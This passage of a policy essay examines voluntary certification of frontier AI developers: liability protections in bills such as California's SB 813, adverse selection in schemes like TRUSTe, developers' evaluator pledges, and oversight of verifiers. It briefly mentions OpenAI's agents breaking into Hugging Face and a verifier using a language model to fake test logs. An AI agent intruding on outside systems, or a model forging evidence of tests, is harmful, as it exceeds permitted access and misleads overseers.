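Fathom seems too generous in describing this as "evidentiary support" that creates "a meaningful market incentive" to take part. Courts commonly let companies show that they followed recognized standards even without a special statute, and Connecticut's conditions restrict this by barring a developer that ignored a required correction from mentioning its verification. The rule may also be awkward to apply, because the judge would have to consider whether the developer was reckless before letting the jury see the evidence, and that could be the main dispute at trial. Still, Connecticut's rule ties protection to the developer's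 behavior after verification better than any version of SB 813 does.

The federal texts make verification mandatory, and the Assembly committee's summary of the Great American AI Act lists no protection from lawsuits. When the law requires verification, legislators don't need to persuade developers to participate by limiting the right to sue of people their models might injure.

### What protection is worth to a developer

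Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of facing a $500 million suit like the hospitals' and a 40% chance of losing it. Its expected liability is 5% × 40% × $500 million, or $10 million a year. Certification costs $4 million a year. The table shows what each form of protection would save the developer. All the figures are illustrative.

| Protection | Chance of losing the suit | Expected liability per year | Saving | Saving after paying for certification |
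|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | $10 million | – | – |
| Immunity, or a complete defense | 0% | $0 | $10 million | $6 million |
| Presumption that halves the chance of losing | 20% | $5 million | $5 million | $1 million |
| Evidence the court may weigh | 35% | $8.75 million | $1.25 million | −$2.75 million |

On these figures, certification pays for itself if it gives the developer immunity or a strong presumption, but not if a court may only weigh it as evidence. In that case, the developer would break even only if the evidence reduced its chance of losing to 24%, or if the chance of a suit rose from 5% to 16% a year.

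The result for the presumption depends on how courts would have read the May 2025 wording. If they had treated it as the weaker kind of presumption, it might have reduced the developer's chance of losing only to 30%. The developer would then have saved $2.5 million, which is less than the cost of certification.

An immunity also saves most of the legal fees, because it ends the suit early. If each suit cost $20 million to defend, an immunity would save up to another $1 million a year on average. Most suits settle before trial, but the odds at trial affect the size of a settlement, so the comparison would be similar.

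TechNet's complaint about weak incentives predates the enacted clause, but judging by these figures, it would still be fair with regard to lawsuits.

### Certainty for developers, losses for victims

The March 2025 bill's findings state that "reducing litigation risk encourages investment and fosters innovation." Part of the argument is that certification would let developers know in advance what they have to do. Without it, a developer deciding how much to test a model has to guess what a jury will consider reasonable several years later, with few earlier cases to guide it. That uncertainty may lead the developer to hold back a useful product or spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on safety.

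Protection could also reward care that ordinary negligence law fails to encourage. In the hospital case, the plaintiffs might lose because they couldn't prove that better safeguards would have stopped the gang. If developers expect to win such cases, the threat of a lawsuit won't make them improve their safeguards, but a verifier could still require them to. Freedman told Axios that certification would create "less risk than the industry standard." If he is right, the public gets fewer accidents in exchange for weaker rights to sue over those that still happen.

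Giving certified developers legal protection benefits the public only if the verifier requires more of them than negligence law does. The March 2025 bill let each MRO decide whether to require more, and it gave developers the same protection no matter how lenient their MRO was.

People injured by certified models would have borne the losses from any mistake. The three advocacy groups that opposed the March bill gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shot down a passenger plane. The developer would have owed nothing if an MRO had certified the system and the developer hadn't meant to destroy the plane. The Judiciary Committee's staff pointed out that the bill would also have undercut SB 243, a then-pending bill that would have let families sue over companion chatbots. A family whose relative died by suicide after a certified chatbot encouraged it couldn't have recovered damages.

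The May amendments partly addressed this by leaving victims free to sue businesses that used a certified model. That wouldn't help much in the hospital case, where the model's user was a criminal gang. A compensation fund would work better. When Congress limited lawsuits against vaccine makers in 1986, it also created a program that pays injured people without requiring them to prove negligence, funded by a tax on vaccines. Neither 2025 version of SB 813 included a fund.

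A complete defense can also keep courts from raising the standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for storm losses because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs had them, but the court reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The March 2025 clause would have barred a court from asking whether an MRO's standard had similarly fallen behind.

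Verifiers can update their standards faster than courts can decide cases, but competition for clients may stop them from making their tests harder. Under a presumption or an evidence rule, verifiers can still revise their standards, and a jury can decide that a standard was too low.

### Care after certification

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Suppose that six months after certification, the developer in the earlier example finds a way around its safeguards. A fix would cost $3 million and cut the chance of a suit in the coming year from 5% to 3%.

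Without protection, the fix saves the developer 2% × 40% × $500 million, or $4 million, so it is worth making. With a complete defense, it saves the developer nothing. If a certificate only counts as evidence and the developer would lose 35% of suits, the fix saves $3.5 million and is still worth making.

A presumption would preserve the developer's reason to be careful only if the developer expected plaintiffs to obtain its internal messages. If the developer's chance of losing stayed at 20%, the fix would save only $2 million, which is less than it costs. But if plaintiffs obtained messages showing that the developer had known about the flaw, those messages would overcome the presumption, raise the chance of losing back to at least 40%, and make the fix worth its cost again.

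The Judiciary Committee's staff also worried that the March 2025 bill would encourage deliberate ignorance. A business that bought a certified model would be liable only for harm it caused intentionally, so it would have a reason not to examine the model for dangers.

The bill's exclusion for intentional misconduct was a poor safeguard against this. Developers rarely want to injure people, and the staff called proof of intent "an extremely high bar." Denying protection for recklessness, as Ball and Connecticut do, is better because a developer that knows about a serious danger and ignores it would lose its protection. It is less effective against a developer that avoids looking for dangers.

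A verifier can also withdraw a certificate. The March 2025 defense depended on the model being certified when the injury happened, so a developer that lost its certificate would have lost protection against later claims. But the verifier would first have had to find the problem and finish decertifying the model, and the advocacy groups noted that the developer would have kept its protection in the meantime. (A verifier that loses its own license raises a separate question about the certificates it has already issued.)

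Connecticut's rule gives developers a reason to fix the flaws that a verifier finds, but less reason to fix flaws they find themselves, unless hiding one counts as misrepresentation. A legislature could address this by requiring developers to report any serious new flaw to the verifier promptly and fix it by an agreed date, or lose protection for harm the flaw causes.

### Penalizing developers that stay out

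In a 2016 article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed a public agency that would certify AI systems as safe but couldn't ban uncertified ones. Companies behind a certified system would have limited liability, meaning that people it injured would have to prove negligence. Companies that sold or used an uncertified system commercially would face strict liability, so people it injured wouldn't have to prove negligence. Those people could also collect the full amount from any company in the chain from designer to operator.

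Scherer's certified developer is therefore in roughly the same position as a developer facing a negligence suit today. The incentive to get certified comes from making developers worse off without certification. Suppose, again for illustration, that strict liability doubles the chance of losing the $500 million suit from 40% to 80%. Expected liability is then $20 million a year without certification and $10 million with it. Certification is worth $10 million a year, as much as a complete defense was in the earlier example, but the victims of certified models can still sue for negligence. The developer also keeps its full $4 million incentive to fix the flaw it discovers after certification.

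This seems like a better way to encourage participation than SB 813's original approach. But strict liability could ruin a small company or university group that can't afford certification, so a law would need to limit it to the largest developers. Strict liability also adds little pressure once the possible damages exceed everything the developer owns.

If private verifiers replaced Scherer's public agency, a developer would be willing to pay up to $10 million a year for a certificate, whether or not the verifier examined the model properly. The state would therefore have even more reason to choose the verifier itself. Legislators would also have to increase companies' liability, which is harder politically than reducing it.

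### Ohio's experience with cybersecurity

Since 2018, Ohio has offered legal protection to companies that follow cybersecurity standards. Its Data Protection Act gives a business an affirmative defense when people sue it, alleging that poor security led to a breach of their personal information. The business must have and follow a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as those published by NIST or ISO. How extensive the program must be depends partly on the business's size, its resources and the sensitivity of the data. When a framework is revised, the business generally has a year to conform to the new version if it wants to keep the defense.

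Under Ohio's defense, no verifier certifies the business in advance. If someone sues, the business has to prove in court that it followed the framework, and the plaintiffs can dispute this. The defense is therefore much harder to use than the one in the March 2025 version of SB 813, which required only a valid certificate. It also gives companies less certainty, because they learn whether their program was good enough only after a breach.

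There is little evidence about whether the law works. Suits over data breaches usually end in dismissal or settlement, so courts seldom have to decide whether a company's security met a framework. Even if more Ohio businesses adopted the frameworks after 2018, the law might not be the reason, since customers and insurers were asking for better security everywhere. Breach counts wouldn't be reliable evidence either, because companies with good security may detect and report more breaches.

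Other states have copied the idea. Utah created an affirmative defense in 2021. Connecticut offered weaker protection that year, barring punitive damages against companies that follow a recognized framework unless they were grossly negligent or worse. The adoption of these laws shows that the approach appeals to legislators, but it isn't evidence that the approach prevents breaches.

### Inducements outside the courtroom

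The March 2025 bill's findings also claimed that complying with standards "confers a strong market advantage." If that were true, developers would have little need for legal protection. Freedman said that certifying bodies would emerge whatever legislatures did, and the Judiciary Committee's staff thought that the trust of buyers and government procurement officers might be enough of a reward.

Government purchasing is probably the most dependable of these rewards because the state controls it. Cloud computing companies already generally need an authorization called FedRAMP to sell to federal agencies, and federally recognized private assessors do much of the checking. In the illustrative case, a developer that made a 10% profit on its sales would need an extra $40 million a year in government contracts to cover the cost of certification, a small amount for a company with billions in revenue.

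California has moved slowly in this direction. Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 892, that would have created a purchasing standard for automated decision systems, because he thought it would delay technology projects and raise their cost. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses describes a January 2026 version of SB 813 that would have had the state commission advise agencies that buy AI, but the commission was later dropped. A purchasing rule also wouldn't bind a developer that decides the contracts aren't worth the trouble.

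Insurers could offer certified developers lower premiums or higher coverage limits, even if the law didn't make insurance compulsory. Insurers have supported safety testing before, when insurance associations helped fund Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s to test electrical equipment that might start fires. But fires were common enough for insurers to learn which equipment was dangerous, and they have little comparable experience with frontier models. A discount would also partly overlap with the value of legal protection. If certification reduced expected liability by $1.25 million, an insured developer would receive much of that benefit through a lower premium.

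Business customers may be more demanding. No general law requires software companies to get a SOC 2 audit of their controls, but many do because large customers ask for one. The Mondaq article advises investors to look at a company's audits too, and to ask more questions if it has none. Such pressure could persuade developers to hire verifiers without a change in liability. The Business Software Alliance objected to SB 813 partly because it feared this pressure.

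Customers mainly want to know about risks to themselves. A bank choosing a model cares whether the model will leak account details, but has much less reason to care whether it could help a stranger make a pathogen. Customers' demand for certificates might therefore produce good audits of privacy and reliability but poor audits of catastrophic risk. Government buyers can ask for good audits of all these risks, since they are supposed to represent the people who would be harmed.

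A state that keeps verification voluntary for frontier developers should probably combine a purchasing requirement with Scherer's stricter liability for those that stay out. Certified developers would remain liable for negligence, and their certificates would count as evidence under conditions like Connecticut's. If verification becomes compulsory, liability rules don't need to encourage developers to join, and ordinary negligence law can remain in place.

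### Detecting a bad bargain

The supervising agency could check whether legal protection was making developers careless by tracking how long they took to fix serious flaws. If a developer usually fixed them within two weeks but began taking two months once it was certified, the protection might be the cause. A sharp cut in internal testing after certification would raise the same suspicion. These measures would be better than counting lawsuits, because strong legal protection would discourage suits even if accidents increased, so a fall in lawsuits wouldn't show that certified models were safer.

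The agency should also track how companies use certificates in court. Settlements and sealed documents could otherwise hide cases in which a developer relied on a certificate despite knowing about the danger. A law could require any company that cites its certification in a lawsuit to send the agency the relevant filings, including those under seal. If several suits exposed dangers that the same verifier had missed, the agency would have reason to examine that verifier's other certificates.

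## Who signs up when certification is optional

An optional certificate can attract the most careful developers or the least careful ones, depending on how hard it is to get. The legal protection it offers is worth more to a risky developer because that developer expects more lawsuits. A risky developer may still stay away if it would have to spend heavily on safety to pass, but it has a strong reason to apply if it could pass without changing anything.

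Suppose legal protection is worth $2 million a year to a careful developer and $10 million to a risky one, and the audit costs each of them $3 million. A strict standard also earns any company that meets it $2 million a year in reputation, but the risky developer would have to spend $15 million a year on improvements to pass. A lax standard earns no reputation and requires no improvements. (The figures are invented.)

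| $ millions a year | Strict: careful | Strict: risky | Lax: careful | Lax: risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Reputation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Audit | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Improvements | 0 | −15 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from joining | +1 | −6 | −1 | +7 |

Only the careful developer joins the strict scheme. The lax scheme leads to adverse selection, because only the risky developer joins it and the certificate goes to the company that least deserves it.

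Under the strict scheme, customers can tell the two companies apart, but the risky developer stays outside and keeps its weak safeguards. A somewhat easier standard might protect the public better. If the required improvements cost $8 million instead of $15 million, the risky developer would gain $1 million by joining, so it would join and improve. If they cost more than $9 million, it would stay out. A voluntary scheme can therefore require only improvements that cost the risky developer no more than the certificate is worth to it.

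### Privacy seals on websites

The clearest evidence of adverse selection comes from TRUSTe, an organization that sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal, using a list of about half a million popular sites.

Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested them automatically. He disclosed that he was on its advisory board. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and check for spyware. The table includes BBBOnLine, a rival seal connected to the Better Business Bureau.

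| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal was more common among untrustworthy sites, at about 38 in every 10,000, than among trustworthy ones, at about 17 in every 10,000. The gap remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which had more ways to be found untrustworthy.

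TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants said about themselves and had revoked two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In its reply to the study, TRUSTe (2006) wrote that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Even if so, turning away 12% doesn't help much if the applicants are worse than average to begin with.

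A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe checked different things. TRUSTe's privacy rules didn't limit spyware or the volume of email, so a site could obey them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman replies that visitors treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. Buyers could make the same mistake with AI, for example by reading a data privacy certificate as evidence that a model is safe.

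TRUSTe's membership also seems to have become less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006, though Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behavior. TRUSTe's founders included respectable companies that preferred private certification to federal regulation. Their reputations made the seal valuable, and more dubious sites could then buy the seal to benefit from that.

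BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members did better than other sites, but only three of them were bad, too few for the difference to be statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine was negative, but also not significant. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the program to new applicants. Slow, detailed reviews are a serious problem for a scheme meant to cover the whole internet, but much less so for one with five possible members.

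### Codes of conduct in the chemical industry

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies worried that the public blamed all of them. In 1989 their trade association created Responsible Care, a program with more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership. Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. No outsider had to check the grades, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

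King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program worked. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities at about 1,500 companies reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility with others of its size in the same line of business.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies and tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry. They were also larger, better known and more focused on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than nonmembers. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the results are better evidence that the program didn't speed up improvement than that it slowed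 improvement down. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period.

Responsible Care is weaker evidence of adverse selection than TRUSTe is, though it is often cited as an example. Many of the companies had presumably joined the trade association for its lobbying, before the program existed. King and Lenox found little difference between the original members and those that joined or left later, and no rush of dirty companies to join. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. The finding that members improved slowly is more relevant to AI, since it suggests that companies can get the benefits of membership without changing much.

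By 2002, the chemical industry had tightened Responsible Care by replacing its old codes and adding a compulsory security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the program.

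### Do penalties attract better members?

Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programs, using a sample of more than 4,000 American companies in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. According to the summary in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003), companies that polluted more tended to join at least one of the programs, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. Unlike the less successful programs, those that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

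This fits the worked example, where a risky company doesn't sign up if it expects to have to improve. But four programs are a small sample, and they differed in more than their penalties. Lenox presents the explanation as speculation.

Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes how a program with penalties operates. The National Association of Chemical Distributors required its members to undergo outside audits. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to submit their environmental policies for review, and later expelled nine more for refusing an on-site audit. By April 2000 the auditors had made more than 120 visits and found that three companies needed a second visit.

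The distributors accepted this because their suppliers, the large chemical manufacturers, were already demanding inspections, and a single shared audit was less trouble than one for each supplier. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large companies impose them on the businesses they trade with. She had no data on whether the distributors' environmental performance improved.

There is also some evidence that outside verification attracts better companies. Independent auditors check whether companies meet ISO 14001, an international standard for managing their effect on the environment. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of American factories, found that the standard attracted companies with better environmental records and that they improved further after adopting it. Other research has not found that certified companies are cleaner, so this isn't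 settled. Still, ISO 14001 is the best counterexample to the idea that voluntary schemes inevitably attract the worst performers.

### A market of five

A privacy seal was useful because visitors knew nothing about most websites. Governments and large customers already know the frontier developers, so they can easily notice which one hasn't joined. If four developers publish good reports from a respected verifier, people will reasonably wonder what the fifth is hiding. This pressure to join is much stronger than what an obscure website or chemical plant faced.

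But the absence of one developer also does more damage. Suppose, again with invented figures, that four developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 1 in 100 chance. If the fifth stays out, the scheme covers 80% of the developers but only about 29% of the expected catastrophes. The participation rate would therefore greatly overstate how much of the risk the scheme covers.

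The fifth developer would also have a strong bargaining position. Losing one member would be much more embarrassing for the organizers of a scheme with five possible members than for a trade association with 160, so they would be tempted to soften the standard to keep everyone in.

King and Lenox mention a more encouraging precedent, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies check one another's safety. Joseph Rees, who studied it in detail, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, and an accident at any plant would have hurt them all. But government regulation limited competition between the companies, and the institute could take its own assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It did so twice, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

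Like the nuclear companies, frontier developers are few, and the public reaction to the Hugging Face attack showed that they share a reputation. But they compete fiercely, and no American regulator has as much power over them as the nuclear regulator has over nuclear companies. A developer that falls behind because of a voluntary audit can't count on anyone to hold its rivals to the same rules.

### What frontier developers have promised

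Frontier developers have already accepted some outside checks that no law required. On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the Trump administration.

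Amodei and Altman pledged to give evaluators roughly the access that employees have. By contrast, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as committing companies to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators." On that description, a company could comply by hiring a consulting firm for a narrow review.

Anthropic began carrying out its pledge in October. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR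 may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three levels, and those at the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish their findings. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without permission but see less than METR. Anthropic compares its approach to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't decide whether to let them in or which of them may publish.

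OpenAI followed on November 16, announcing its agreements with four outside assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. He fears the company is retreating from the stronger promise, though he hopes the first agreements will lead to fuller access. A common weakness of voluntary commitments is that a company that has made two promises can keep the easier one and truthfully announce that it has honored its commitment.

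Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, had warned about this kind of problem before OpenAI announced the agreements. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the September pledges but said they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored the findings when making decisions. Apollo has an interest in well-funded evaluations, but its conditions are reasonable, and a company can fail to meet any of them without breaking the accord as Anthropic describes it.

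The other four signatories have made less visible progress. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* names Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as parties to the accord but reports no similar access at any of them. Amazon, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek aren't among the six signatories, though an agreement with the White House was never likely to include Chinese companies. Companies that didn't sign aren't necessarily careless, but their models can still be dangerous.

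It is hard to tell whether the pledges attracted careful companies or risky ones, because a company can be sincere about safety and also worried about its reputation. Anthropic had already worked with METR on several reviews of its risk reports, which suggests that it valued outside criticism. OpenAI made its pledge two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, when it needed to restore trust.

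The pledges also came while legislators were considering compulsory audits. Lenox argues that the threat of regulation is one of the main reasons companies regulate themselves, and that some will join a voluntary program as long as it costs them less than the regulation they expect without it. If so, participation might decline once the threat passed. Companies' behavior in the autumn of 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how they would behave when legislators aren't considering compulsory audits.

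### Improving a voluntary scheme

A strict entry standard protects the meaning of the certificate, and the evidence from ISO 14001 and the programs that expelled members gives this remedy some support. But it doesn't get the risky developer in the worked example to sign up, because that developer would rather go without certification.

**Public lists of refusals and withdrawals.** A risky developer may apply to a strict scheme without improving anything, hoping the verifier will miss its problems. Suppose the verifier refuses a careful developer 10% of the time and a risky one 60% of the time. Each pays the $3 million for the audit whether or not it is certified.

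If refusals are secret, the careful developer gains $0.6 million on average by applying, and the risky one gains $1.8 million. If a public refusal costs a company $5 million in reputation, the careful developer still gains $0.1 million on average, but the risky one loses $1.2 million and doesn't apply. The probabilities and the $5 million are made up. Publishing refusals deters the risky developer mainly because that developer expects to fail. But it nearly deters the careful one too, so it works only if verifiers rarely refuse careful developers.

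The list should include companies that withdraw partway through an audit. Otherwise, a company could stay off it by quitting as soon as it saw an unfavorable draft. The distributors' association kept the names of the companies it expelled secret, which removed much of the deterrent. There are so few frontier developers that an agency could go further and publish the status of every one, including those that had never applied.

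Scherer's stricter liability for uncertified developers would make the certificate more valuable. Suppose the certificate becomes worth $1 million a year more to the careful developer and $8 million more to the risky one. Under the strict standard in the first table, each would gain $2 million by joining. The risky developer would spend the $15 million on improvements, which no other voluntary remedy here would get it to do.

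The same rule would be harmful under the lax standard, because the risky developer would gain $15 million a year from a certificate that required no changes, while the careful one would only break even. Legislators shouldn't penalize uncertified developers until they know that the certificate is hard to get.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Making audits mandatory removes the choice. Illinois has done this by enacting SB 315, which requires yearly audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, starting in 2028. These developers can't decline on the grounds that the certificate isn't worth the cost, and the public won't have to guess why a company stayed out.

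Selection problems can still arise under SB 315, which lets the developer choose an auditor that the state hasn't licensed. A company that would have avoided a voluntary audit can look for a lenient auditor instead. The revenue threshold also leaves out any developer that builds a dangerous model before it earns much money. Nobody has yet completed an audit under the Illinois requirement, so there is no evidence of how well it works.

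The most practical objection to mandates is that there aren't enough competent auditors. The trade groups that fought AB 1405 made this objection, and Europe's shortage of notified bodies shows what can happen when a requirement takes effect before there are enough people to carry it out. This is a good reason to phase in a mandate, as Illinois has done, and to license verifiers in the meantime, but not to keep audits optional permanently, since verifiers will invest more if they know that clients are coming.

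Mandates can also protect large companies from competition. Lenox notes that some antitrust experts suspect leading companies of using industry standards to force out cheaper rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic, which supported SB 315, can afford an audit more easily than a startup can. But a company with $500 million in revenue would spend only 0.6% of it on a $3 million audit. The objection would be much stronger against a mandate that covered every AI developer.

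A third worry is that companies will do only what the law requires. Lenox argues that self-regulation loses most of its efficiency when companies are forced to follow their industry's standards, and Nash warns that private codes could become as rigid as public rules. Anthropic probably gives METR more access than an annual compliance audit would involve. If legislators had required such audits first, Anthropic might have allowed nothing more.

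The law can reduce this risk by setting a minimum and leaving developers free to offer more. METR's work with Anthropic is also a poor argument against requiring anything of other developers, because the access Anthropic volunteers doesn't extend to their models.

Finally, if every company must have a certificate, holding one no longer distinguishes careful companies from careless ones. This would matter if the certificate recorded only a pass or fail, but verifiers could also publish what they found, so that customers could compare companies that had passed.

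A strict voluntary scheme is probably enough for ordinary business software, because customers can avoid a vendor that refuses an audit and bear much of the harm if they don't. People who might die in a catastrophe can't protect themselves by choosing a different vendor. A single large frontier developer that stays out of the scheme could account for most of the danger, so verification should be compulsory for the largest developers once there are enough competent verifiers. Until then, public lists are cheap and would show legislators which companies they most need to compel.

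### How to tell who is joining

An agency could repeat Edelman's test by paying an independent laboratory to run the same safety tests on every publicly available frontier model, certified or not. If certified models did worse, something would be wrong with the scheme. Five developers are too few for reliable statistics, but a large gap that persisted over several generations of models would justify an investigation.

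A developer that applies just after an accident or a lawsuit may want the certificate mainly for protection. It may also have learned from its mistake, so the agency shouldn't reject the application for its timing, but the verifier should check whether anything has changed.

Which developers leave the scheme matters as much as which ones join. If the developer with the best safety record left because it no longer wanted to share a certificate with the others, the scheme would lose the member that gave it credibility. TRUSTe's experience suggests looking at newer members separately, because the founders' good record can hide a decline in the average for years.

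## Checking the verifiers' work

A license shows only that a verifier once satisfied the supervising agency. The agency has to keep examining the verifier's work to find out whether its later findings are reliable. Its options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, are to read yearly reports, inspect files, run backchecks on a sample, plant faults that a competent verifier should find, compare two verifiers on the same model, and investigate after an incident.

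### Yearly reports

Reviewing a verifier's yearly report takes the agency little more than the time to read it. One or two officials can compare it with the previous year's and notice a new funder or an abandoned test, without access to the developer's models. But verifiers write their own reports, so a verifier can pass the review by describing good methods that it doesn't follow.

This is the only regular check in SB 813 as enacted. The table uses the text on GovBuddy to compare it with the fuller report in the Virginia General Assembly's February 2026 draft, which never became law.

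| What the agency might want to know | SB 813 | Virginia draft |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Summaries | Description |
| Changes in funding and governance that affect independence | Yes | Yes |
| Which systems passed | No | Yes |
| Results of assessments | No | Totals only |
| Whether developers fixed the problems | No | Totals only, without names |
| Serious risks outside the verifier's license | No | Yes, without names |

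An SB 813 report also has to include any changes to the information in the verifier's application. But the agency couldn't learn from the report how many models the verifier had assessed, how many had serious problems, or whether the verifier had run its tests at all, so a verifier could approve every model after a cursory review and still file a complete and truthful report.

The verifier can redact trade secrets and security details even in the agency's copy. It must keep the unredacted information for five years, but no clause expressly entitles the agency to see it.

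The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes an Anthropic framework under which a developer's evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report and say publicly whether the redactions were appropriate. The agency could do the same for verifiers' reports.

### Inspecting the files

A verifier's files include its test logs, computing records, drafts and messages to the developer. They can show that it skipped a test, reached a conclusion without evidence, or removed a serious finding after the developer complained. The agency needs reviewers who have run evaluations, because an accountant could confirm that a log exists but not that the test made sense.

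Under SB 813, the agency must consider poor documentation when deciding whether to suspend a verifier. The agency can't judge documentation without seeing it, so licenses should require verifiers to let it inspect their records. According to Mondaq, AB 1405 has a ten-year record-keeping rule, but the rule may not cover tests of what a model can do. Virginia's draft avoided this gap by applying its ten-year rule to all of a verifier's assessments and monitoring.

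The best-known inspector of this kind is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects firms every year if they have more than 100 such clients, and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff.

In 2024 the PCAOB found that in 39% of the audits it reviewed, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure was 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms, it fell from 26% to 20%. These rates don't describe all audits, because the PCAOB mostly chooses ones that look risky. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. But the figures show that licensed, experienced firms often do inadequate work even when they know someone may inspect it.

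Some evidence suggests that inspections help. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, including some in countries that barred PCAOB inspections. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that barred inspections may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide.

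Audit firms can also cheat. KPMG, one of the four largest, obtained confidential information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and staff altered past audit work before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams. A firm that verifies AI companies could go further and use a language model to write convincing logs of tests it never ran.

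The agency could require each verifier to file a digital fingerprint of its records when it finishes an assessment. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the files, and it would no longer match if anyone later edited them. The agency would choose which files to inspect only after receiving the code. It would also have to repeat some of the tests, because the fingerprint wouldn't expose logs that were false from the start.

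### Backchecks on a sample

The agency or its contractor can expose invented or careless work by repeating some of a verifier's tests, as the Gujarat experiment did. Hadfield and Clark suggest a similar check for banking, in which a government could examine random samples of transactions from each private regulator's clients to see how much money laundering the regulator had missed.

To backcheck a verifier's test of an AI model, the agency needs the same version of the model, the same settings and enough computing time. The original version may be gone within weeks, so the law should require developers to keep a frozen copy of every version that a verifier assesses. Many models also answer the same prompt differently each time, so the agency should repeat a test several times before accusing anyone.

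A verifier could pass every backcheck by honestly running easy tests. To detect this, the agency would have to do its own assessment of a few models, looking for whatever the verifier should have found. The federal government has done this with hospitals for decades.

The Joint Commission, a private nonprofit, accredits most American hospitals. Its approval lets them treat patients under Medicare, the federal health program for older people, without routine government inspections. To check the Joint Commission's work, the federal agency that runs Medicare has state inspectors inspect a sample of accredited hospitals, usually within 60 days of the Joint Commission's own inspection.

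The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, analyzed 500 of these surveys from 2000 to 2002 in *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004). State inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed them at 123 of those hospitals (78%). It had missed about 69% of the individual deficiencies.

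The two sets of inspectors visited at different times, and a hospital can get worse in two months. Many of the missed deficiencies concerned buildings and fire safety, which the state inspectors examined more closely. These differences probably explain some of the gap, but it is too large to dismiss. The figures are also old, but in 2024 the Medicare agency proposed stricter rules for accreditors, partly because state inspectors were still finding serious problems that accreditors had missed.

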